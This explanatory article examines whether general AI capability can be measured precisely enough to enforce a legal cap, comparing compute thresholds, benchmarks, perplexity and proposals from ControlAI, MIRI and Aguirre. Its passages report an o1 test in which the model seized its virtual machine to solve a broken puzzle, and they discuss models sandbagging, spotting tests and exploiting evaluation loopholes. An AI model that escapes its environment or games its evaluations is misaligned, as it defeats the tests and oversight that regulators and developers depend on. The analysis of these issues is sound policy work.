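# Measuring general AI capability precisely enough to enforce a cap

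## What a cap on general AI capability asks of measurement

A cap on general AI capability is a legal upper limit on how well an AI system may perform across many kinds of cognitive task. The limit may apply to capability itself or to a proxy that inspectors can measure more easily. People who propose a cap usually want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all such tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, adopts it. Some authors instead reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms all humans combined.

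The idea reached the US Congress in September 2026, when Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose a federal agency to enforce the ban and prison terms of up to 20 years. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the AI developer OpenAI, made a milder proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither proposal has legal force. The House and Senate versions of the bill both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January.

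To enforce a cap on general AI capability, an inspector has to measure a system's capability against it. A speed limit is set in kilometres per hour, a unit drivers and police share, and a radar gun can measure a car's speed. General capability has no agreed unit or measuring instrument, and proposals for a cap differ on whether researchers can develop them.

### How a model comes by its abilities

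*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a large model. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

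Developers then adapt the base model for use through post-training. They train it on chosen examples, and they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, for instance according to whether a maths answer is correct. After that they put the model inside a system with a chat window, web access and scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan ahead and act on a computer.

Developers do not write abilities into a model. They adjust its weights until its errors shrink and then see what it can do, whereas an aircraft designer can calculate a top speed from thrust and drag before the aircraft is built. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. Both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the race for superintelligence, so the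 claim supports the institute's position. But Altman has made a similar point, calling the prediction of the next model's abilities "a fun guessing game".

Abilities also keep growing after pretraining ends. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, when a model works through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The same base model can show quite different abilities, depending on the tools, time and further training it gets. A law that caps "a model" has to specify which of these abilities it covers. Sanders and Casar's ban reaches any system that exhibits the forbidden capabilities or that someone "can easily" modify to exhibit them, and an inspector could apply the second part only by trying the modifications.

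### The measures now in use

A capability evaluation is a test of what a trained model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, applies the term to both quick automated question sets and long trials in which experts probe a model or novices attempt a task with and without its help. The quick tests often give weaker evidence.

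A benchmark is an evaluation that uses the same tasks and scoring for every model, so that results can be compared across models and over time. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish between them, and researchers have to write a harder one.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Because it is an input, a developer knows it roughly before the run starts, without testing the model. The House bill uses it only to define an "advanced" system. The Standard gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the head of the new department would adjust every year.

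The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. METR estimates the horizon from the model's successes and failures on tasks of known length. The success rate is usually 50%, but the chart shown in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) uses 80%. A legal limit on the time horizon would have to fix the rate, because the same model has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%.

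OpenAI wants to base its limits on a different number, perplexity, together with other evaluations. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gives the right continuation a one-in-four chance scores 4, and a perfect predictor scores 1, so lower is better. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure perplexity throughout training, before ordinary benchmarks become very informative.

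### Six jobs for a measure

To enforce a cap on general AI capability, a regulator needs a measure that defines the forbidden level, helps people foresee a breach, detects one when it happens, gives different evaluators the same answer, has a known error, and resists manipulation by those trying to avoid a penalty. Enforcing a speed limit requires the same things of a measure of speed, but most of them are harder to achieve for general capability.

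The first problem is defining what the cap limits. CeSIA compares a vague definition to saying that an object "moved 5" without specifying metres, feet or royal cubits, which would make a speed limit unenforceable. Common definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, have this defect. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, doesn't specify which humans or which work. The bill in Congress has the same problem. Its sponsors' summary describes superintelligence as matching or exceeding human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The Standard describes AI that surpasses humans across most fields, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. The news reports are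 paraphrases, and a court would use the bill's own text, but a system that equals people at a third of all tasks is arguably illegal under the sponsors' wording and legal under the news reports'.

CeSIA proposes replacing the adjectives with two numbers: the share of skilled adults a system outperforms, and the share of cognitive tasks on which it does so, as in "75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks". On this scale, superintelligence means outperforming 100% of humans on nearly 100% of tasks. This is an improvement, but calculating a percentage of tasks requires an agreed list of tasks, with weights, and no such list exists.

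A speeding driver can slow down, but a developer who exceeds a capability cap has already built a model that may be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers themselves acknowledge that some models may not be safe even to create, since a thief could copy one or a capable enough model could break out of its containment. The regulator therefore wants to know before a training run starts whether the resulting model will exceed the cap. Some plans limit training compute for this purpose, much as a small engine keeps a moped from reaching 120 kilometres an hour. Others ask developers to forecast the result with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's size, data or compute to its prediction error.

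If the forecast fails, someone still has to detect the breach, and it is hard to know when to test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model early in development, because the model has not yet had the fine-tuning it needs to answer properly. A test at release comes late if the developer is already using the model internally, and the result goes out of date when someone gives the model better tools. A regulator would need to test repeatedly and decide which changes require a new test.

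Two evaluators should get the same result for the same model, just as two officers with radar guns should read the same speed for the same car. They will do so only if they use the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, and if they catch problems such as test answers that leaked into the training data or refusals that look like inability. Perplexity values are also hard to compare between laboratories, even though calculating them is plain arithmetic. Pachocki himself concedes this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relies on TechCrunch. One reason is that the values depend on the test text and on how each model's software splits that text into pieces. He also concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a source of much recent progress.

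German police subtract 3 kilometres an hour from speed camera readings below 100 before they fine anyone. They can do this because they know how far the camera may err. Nobody can give the matching figure for general capability. Repeated runs reduce the random part of the error but not the systematic part. An evaluator who misses the right prompt, tool or training method will underestimate the model and cannot tell this from the score. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumption that evaluators have fully elicited a model's capacity to act on its own. Scores can also be too high. Bengio and colleagues find that pre-release results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

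Developers have commercial reasons to keep their systems' measured capability below the cap, and they run many of the tests themselves. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time to contribute to a common measure, but the values come from the company's internal code and, InfoCom reports, outsiders cannot verify them. A developer could also test a system without its best tools and add them afterwards. Models can also distort test results. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms.

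None of the measures in use meets all six requirements. Training compute is strong on forecasting and repeatability but weak on definition, because it counts operations rather than abilities. Evaluations come closer to measuring the abilities that worry people, but their results arrive late, vary with the tester and have an unknown margin of error.

### Caps and triggers

A speed limit is a cap because nobody may exceed it, however good their brakes are. A trigger is a level at which some duty begins. For example, much of Europe allows electric bicycles whose motors keep assisting above 25 kilometres an hour, but requires them to have a number plate and insurance.

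Most thresholds that AI companies have adopted specify the safeguards that must be in place once a model has a certain capability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. In METR's template, *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer checks that its models stay below a "General Capability Threshold", and stricter measures take effect if they do not. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, took a similar approach in an outline for legislation published on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, but Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

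Several proposals mix caps and triggers. The House bill uses its threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a pause that would last until the new department has staff and rules, and sets no number for the permanent ban. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, has a hard limit on computation and a lower threshold above which developers must follow international standards. OpenAI describes limits that could move as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, and a developer could pass a threshold after showing that its safeguards suffice. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is closer to a series of triggers than to a cap, although Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

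A cap leaves less room for measurement error than a trigger does. A trigger that fires too early leads to some extra testing and precaution, so its designers can set it low and use a crude proxy. The METR template does this, with conservative scores because benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". A trigger that fires late may still leave time to act, provided the warning signs appear well before the danger, which Barnett and Thiergart regard as an assumption nobody can yet justify. A cap set low to allow for error permanently outlaws useful systems, but if it is set close to the forbidden level, a test that underestimates capability lets through a system the law is meant to prevent.

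### Four views

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024), a campaign group's plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, looks forward to a "science and metrology of intelligence" that would let people measure intelligence directly. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would instead cap the computing power used to train and run models, which inspectors can count. A law could also limit particular capabilities, each with its own tests, starting from the thresholds that developers already name in their safety frameworks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, one on which an extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. If he is right, it is uncertain whether general capability is a quantity that a law can cap.

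## The plan to draw the line with a science of intelligence

In *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, ControlAI's staff asked what it would take to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, and proposed a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries set up regulators and pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence for those 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they build international institutions so that the limits survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists develop the foundations for powerful AI under human control, including a science of intelligence and its metrology, the study of how to measure it.

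Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, explained the reasoning that month in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Gus Docker. He expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. He said the 20-year target makes policy writers check rigorously whether their measures would hold for that long. Without a number, they might settle for measures that help only a little. Twenty years also gives governments time to found institutions and scientists time to lay the groundwork of a new field.

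### The four conditions of Phase 0

The first of Phase 0's four safety conditions forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. Without it, Miotti argues, systems could advance at machine speed past any limit regulators had set. The rule covers only "found systems", the plan's term for AI, including language models, that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the program themselves. Miotti wants the rule to stop GPT-4 from considerably helping to develop GPT-5, but he has no objection to a model that transcribes its developers' meetings. He leaves the cases in between to the courts.

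The second condition forbids systems that can break out of their environment. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its model o1. The testers gave o1 a computer security puzzle that a fault had made impossible to solve. The model gained control of the virtual machine around the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It crossed one boundary but never left the server. People disagree on whether this counts as a breakout, so Miotti wants outside inspectors to judge such cases instead of the company.

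The third condition forbids "unbounded" systems, whose developers cannot say in advance what the systems will and won't be able to do. Developers can already say this about some narrow AI. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures, and its developers can be confident that it will do nothing else. Miotti thinks developers could also set bounds on a general system, at least for specified dangers. A company might show that its model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any on its own.

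The fourth condition, the cap on general capability, limits the general intelligence of AI systems so that none can reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The first two conditions protect this cap, because a system that could improve itself or escape could also get past it. But neither condition helps an inspector measure general intelligence.

### Intelligence as a measurable quantity

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and treats it as a physical phenomenon like any other. People can already rank things roughly by intelligence. A rock has about none, a flower responds a little to its surroundings, and a mouse does more than a flower. But nobody can say whether an AI system is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. Researchers at AI companies have the same problem. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* says it is hard to know how close AGI is because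 empirical tools are lacking.

He compares this with the early history of temperature. People could feel hot and cold long before they could measure either, and they began with crude comparisons, such as putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot. Then they experimented, drew up scales and learned to make predictions. He could have taken the comparison further. Fahrenheit published his scale in 1724, more than a century before Kelvin proposed an absolute scale based on theory in 1848. In the meantime, instrument makers built useful thermometers without knowing what heat was. They needed fixed points that anyone could reproduce, such as melting ice and boiling water. If intelligence resembles temperature, regulators could have a usable measure long before scientists have a full theory.

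Miotti proposes using the performance of human workers as a fixed point. He says machine learning researchers have spent ten years chasing "brittle" benchmarks, which developers soon beat, sometimes by training on the test's own content. He thinks harder tests do not solve this, because they show only how AIs rank against each other, and a policymaker learns little from a two-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT. He would give AI systems the same real tasks as remote workers and record exactly where they fail. The results could show, for example, whether a model can automate 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. He wants governments to formalise these comparisons, with economists and the state-run AI safety institutes doing much of the work.

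This is a sensible place to start, but salespeople vary, unlike the melting point of ice. A regulator would have to choose which workers to use as the benchmark, which OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify. The comparison with temperature also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes.

### A line and a safety factor

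Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that with a proper scale, the problem of superintelligence would have a simple solution. Scientists would find the level of intelligence that leads to superintelligence, regulators would apply a safety factor to set a lower limit, and developers would stop before they reached that limit. People could then use all the AI below it. In engineering, a safety factor is the load that breaks a part divided by the load the rules allow. If a rope breaks at 1,000 kilograms and the safety factor is five, nobody may hang more than 200 kilograms from it.

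Existing scaling laws cannot show where to draw the line. Miotti calls them useful empirical observations without a grounding in theory. From them, a developer can expect ten times the compute to produce a more powerful system, but cannot tell at what point the system will match people at programming or start to persuade them.

A good measure of intelligence could score existing systems, but it would not show the score at which AI becomes dangerous. Engineers know the breaking load of a rope because they have broken ropes like it. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find the level at which AI overpowers humanity, so scientists would have to calculate it, which requires a theory of intelligence as well as a scale.

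Miotti cites the first atomic bomb as a precedent. Its makers tried to calculate beforehand whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and they could do so only because they had a theory of nuclear physics. He adds that bomb makers still made dangerous mistakes, and some detonations were far larger than they expected. The best-known case, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, released about two and a half times the predicted energy. A safety factor of two would not have covered that error, and nuclear physics in 1954 was far more mature than any theory of intelligence is now.

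### The limit comes before the science

The fourth condition applies from the start of the plan, in Phase 0. The science that would show where to put the limit comes in Phase 2, which depends on the ban and the international institutions already working. The first cap therefore has to be set without that science.

Miotti admits that "we have a really hard time drawing this line right now", and calls compute the best stand-in available but "still a proxy". He gives two examples of what it misses. Developers got far better models from the same compute when they adopted the Chinchilla scaling laws, which changed how they divided that compute between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI's o1 then improved by using more compute while answering questions, which a count of training operations leaves out.

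Miotti proposes using several measures at once, so that one catches what another misses. The plan caps the total computing power of each data centre as well as the size of a training run. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then need years to train a forbidden model, or would have to smuggle in more chips. Miotti compares this delay to nuclear breakout time, the time a country would need to make a bomb if it abandoned its commitments.

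ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief in circulation by May 2025, proposes requiring licences for developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre just below its threshold, running without a break, would take about 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold.

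The second safeguard compares AI systems with remote workers. If a system outperforms them, regulators would treat it as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. This would catch a breakthrough in algorithms and needs no theory of intelligence, but it leaves no safety factor. Miotti reasons that people can do AI research, so an AI as generally capable as a person could do it too and would quickly lead to more powerful AI. He calls this level "danger territory", and the test triggers at about the same level. A regulator could set the trigger lower, for example at half of the workers' tasks, but would have little basis for choosing that figure over another.

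The third safeguard is that Miotti places the burden of proof on the company. Under the condition against unbounded systems, a developer must show before deployment that its system will not do certain dangerous things. If nobody can measure the system well enough to show this, the system is illegal. Poor measurement then leads the regulator to forbid too much, which is the safer mistake for a plan meant to prevent extinction. In this respect, Phase 0 depends less on a science of intelligence than its fourth condition suggests.

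A strict regulator might approve very few of today's general models, because developers train them on text about almost everything, and Miotti himself says that people keep discovering new abilities in a model as much as a year after its tests. The standard in ControlAI's brief is somewhat easier to meet, because it requires a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. A developer could make that argument about a model that has those capabilities but also has strong safeguards.

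### Whether the theory can come first

Docker doubted that the science would arrive in time. He said that inventors have usually tinkered, sold a product, seen it fail and improved it, and that the grand theory came later, as with the steam engine. Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Carnot published the first theory of heat engines in 1824.

Miotti agreed that developers can build AI without a theory, since they are doing so now, but he argued that they cannot make it safe this way. When a factory explodes or a plane crashes, the survivors learn from it. If an accident could reach all of humanity, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

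If Miotti is right about the danger, this is a strong reason to want the theory first, but it does not show that scientists can get it first. Docker's point was about how people acquire knowledge. If theory does grow out of experience with working machines, a ban on more advanced machines would also slow progress on the theory.

Miotti answers this better by calling the choice between theory and tinkering a false one. Scientists already have many AI systems to study. They can compare these with people, task by task, and work up from simple problems to harder ones. He also wants them to take old tests more seriously. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, and for decades people accepted it as the mark of real AI. Docker observed that when AI passed it, some people decided it had never been a good test. Miotti would treat the result as crude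 evidence and build a better test from it.

Phase 1 could provide some evidence about more advanced systems through an international laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. GUARD could do research forbidden to private companies, with security at the level of a national defence project. Its scientists could observe systems closer to the line than anyone else's, but they would have to know how close those systems were, which is the original problem in its hardest form.

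### Criticism of the measurements

In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, an early critic checked the source for the introduction's claim that humanity can create AI that rivals humanity itself. The source was a March 2023 *Scientific American* article whose writer had given ChatGPT an IQ test and put its score at 155. The critic thought the claim was probably true but that the article did not support it. An IQ score ranks a person among other people who took the same test, and a machine's score may reflect the many similar questions in its training data. Miotti does not rely on such results. In the interview he calls IQ tests and exams a welcome start but says much more rigorous work is needed.

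Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was algorithmic progress, which regulators cannot easily block by monitoring large data centres. Miotti's test against remote workers partly addresses this objection. But the faster algorithms improve, the more the plan depends on that test rather than on compute, which inspectors can already count.

The first condition also raised a dispute about scope. One of the plan's authors told a critic that the definition of found systems excludes most software. The next commenter asked whether it would still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. As worded, it does. The rule would then depend on how much a language model had contributed to its successor, and nobody has a unit for measuring that either. If a programmer has a model draft some training code and then rewrites half of it, an inspector has no obvious way to decide whether the model's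 help was considerable.

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, invited people to look for ways the plan could fail. Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined all six of the plan's policies. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, Giftson T concluded that the policies on AI capabilities "lack technical soundness" and proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up.

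This is one entrant's verdict from a brief competition, so it is weak evidence, but the proposed remedy follows from Miotti's own premise. If nobody can yet measure general intelligence, regulators cannot reliably allow general systems up to a limit. Under a moratorium they would only have to decide whether a system is general at all, which would still be hard in some cases, though probably fewer. ControlAI would have to give up part of its plan, which Miotti stresses would stop superintelligence and leave other AI development free to continue. Giftson T did not think even a moratorium would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

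A reviewer of the entry picked out sandbagging as one of the problems it raised. The problem is most serious for the comparison with remote workers. People usually work hard in a trial because they want to be paid, but a model or its developer may have a reason to do badly in a test that decides whether the model is legal. The makers of thermometers never faced this problem, because water's temperature does not depend on what the reading will be used for. Miotti himself advises people to think of advanced AI agents as adversaries, unlike nuclear weapons, which just sit there, and inspectors who took his advice would have to doubt every low score.

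### What ControlAI asks of lawmakers

By 2025 the organisation had turned the plan into proposals that a single country could adopt. ControlAI's brief would forbid AI systems to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, even if they were below the compute thresholds. A regulator could withdraw the licences of a company that broke this rule, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. Compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks" would together determine which companies had to follow the safety rules. The brief gives figures for compute but does not specify a benchmark or a score. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds with advice from a group of scientists.

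Legislators often leave technical limits to experts, and doing so here lets the AI Safety Board change a test when models outgrow it. But the board would have to write its benchmarks without the science that Phase 2 is supposed to produce, whereas a board that sets a limit on a poison can consult toxicologists who have measured its effects.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, on the organisation's website in early 2026, invites citizens to put its policies to lawmakers and officials. In a UK pilot, more than 20 parliamentarians gave public support in under three months. The policies would ban deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, require companies to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it, and license advanced development. The campaign defines superintelligence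 as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. That threshold is much higher than the one in the brief. An AI that beat every individual person at general tasks, but not all of them together, would fall between the two.

Because the ban covers deliberate development of superintelligence, a prosecutor has to prove intent. A company's plans, internal messages and public statements can show this, and a court can weigh them without a scale of intelligence. Miotti points out that some companies openly name superintelligence as their goal. A country could enforce this ban now. It would miss a developer who built superintelligence by accident, which Miotti also fears, so the ban on precursors would have to stop that developer earlier. Evaluators can test for hacking or automated research one ability at a time, without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

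## The case for capping computing power instead of capability

ControlAI treats computing power as a stand-in until scientists learn to measure intelligence. Other people who want to prevent superintelligence would base the whole prohibition on it. They argue that a regulator who cannot tell where dangerous AI begins can still stop developers well short of it. This works only if dangerous AI requires more computing power than the cap allows, so supporters have to give some reason for the cap they choose.

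Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make their case in a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and one of them, Barnett, also co-wrote *Declare and Justify*. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which may take decades.

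### A limit below existing models

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, and the treaty would not require them to. If a developer exceeds the compute limits without authorisation, the coalition presumes it is trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show inspectors the training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to further train a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Inspectors would check compliance by locating the world's AI chips and keeping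 every large cluster in monitored facilities, which is feasible because few companies make the chips and big training runs need thousands of them.

The authors picked 10²⁴ operations by looking at existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The ban therefore starts slightly below the computing power used to train models that anyone could already download. The authors did not expect models under that line to be dangerous with the algorithms of mid-2025, and they wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

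The lower limit of 10²² operations is meant to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to reach it. Sixteen is also the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside the monitored facilities, so a secret run would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. They would rather limit what the trained system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training.

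One precedent for capping computing power is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large ships. It shows that states can agree to a limit below what they already have. But displacement was only a proxy for fighting power, and in the following years naval architects designed ships with more fighting power per ton.

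### What would wear the limit down

AI developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. The MIRI authors use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the legal limit about a year after DeepSeek trained it, and gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half.

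The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They would allow work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, and think the ban is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. The coalition would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The compute limit depends on these checks, which are much weaker than counting operations.

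A steady threefold gain would at least give the coalition warning, but a single invention might not. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. They add that researchers could undermine the limit by finding an approach other than deep learning that needs far less computing, and developers could do so by following o1 in relying more on computing when models run. The treaty mainly limits training, because controls on running models would be more invasive. The authors thought the treaty would suffice if states adopted it at once, and expected its chances to worsen with delay.

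### A higher limit and a three-part target

In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ operations per second, which he converts to about 100,000 H100 chips. The speed limit would restrict a system that needs little training but uses a lot of computing when it runs.

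He also has a stricter counting rule in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, where the total covers every computation that could have changed the output, including the preparation of training data. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the small model's total includes the large model's training. Without this rule, a developer could use most of the computing to train the large model and declare only the computing used to train the small one.

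An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would agree the limits with the signatory states. It could lower them to offset better algorithms, or raise them if that became safe. Aguirre suggests judging safety by a standard such as provable guarantees.

Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. MIRI's limit is just below the compute used to train models that people had already used and tested. Aguirre's was higher than any system's training compute when he wrote, so nobody had experience with a model at that limit. He says a higher or lower limit might prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute.

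He does not claim that the limit makes everything below it safe. He thinks a limit on compute would probably not stop a dangerous AGI unless it were quite low. His 10²⁷ is a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. For AGI he uses a different target, the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence:

- A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long, consequential tasks without much human oversight, like a self-driving car. GPT-4 does not qualify.
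- It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope and can do tasks that its developers did not train it for. GPT-4 qualifies and AlphaFold does not.
- It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

The rules tighten as a system combines more of these properties. A developer whose system is strong in two of them must register before training and pass independent audits before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the developer's safety plan before training starts, and the developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within set bounds. Developers of such systems would also be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. They could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system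 is weak, narrow or passive, or that they used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

Someone has to decide whether a general model matches experts "across a broad range of tasks", a phrase with the same vagueness that CeSIA criticised in definitions of AGI. Because the authority must approve the plan before training, the developer also has to predict whether the model will meet this standard. Aguirre's ban on superintelligence doesn't require measuring general capability, but his rules for AGI do. Those rules are triggers, so they can tolerate more error than the compute cap.

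### A filter or a ban

Governments already use compute thresholds, though to trigger extra obligations rather than to impose a cap. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, but may argue that the model poses no such risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend this use of compute but advise against relying on it much more heavily. They say that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk. Each correlation is loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. For instance, specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, but some could still be dangerous.

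Some proponents of compute thresholds want to use them as a first filter to pick out the models that regulators should examine. Capability tests and risk assessments would then decide what the developer has to do. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check first whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration, and study the risk in detail only if it does.

Supporters of a compute cap think compute is the best measure available for enforcing a limit on AI. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer using the same algorithms cannot cut it without making the model less capable, whereas they might lower a model's benchmark score without weakening the model much.

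Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The MIRI draft imposes the strictest duty possible, a ban, at a level that Heim and Koessler placed below the frontier even in 2024. They called a threshold there very cautious and the most likely to burden harmless models. It would also affect many more people than Aguirre's higher limit. They estimated the computing cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million. At that rate, a run at MIRI's limit would cost roughly $700,000, which a small company could afford, and a run at Aguirre's would cost roughly $700 million, which only a few very large companies could.

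The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a mistake would do, which better measurement of compute would not settle. Heim and Koessler want a trigger, for which some false alarms are acceptable. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, could kill everybody. On that view, a crude measure that outlaws a thousand harmless models is worth having if it also stops the dangerous one. Somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that developers would have ample warning, has little reason to accept a ban on so many harmless models.

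Experts outside these two groups are split. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. The results appear in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Some respondents liked that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Others thought developers could game it and that compute thresholds would soon stop working. But respondents widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

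The survey is weaker evidence against the MIRI plan than it looks, because the respondents were judging compute as a way of telling which systems are dangerous. Scher and colleagues would forbid all models above 10²⁴ operations on the grounds that nobody can tell which ones are dangerous. The survey also took place a year before their draft appeared, and its lead author works at the same centre as Heim and Koessler, so its questions may favour the filter side of the argument.

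*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that uses compute as a filter and could stop a dangerous project. Scholefield and Barten are at the Existential Risk Observatory, which is concerned with threats to human survival. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory like ControlAI's GUARD.

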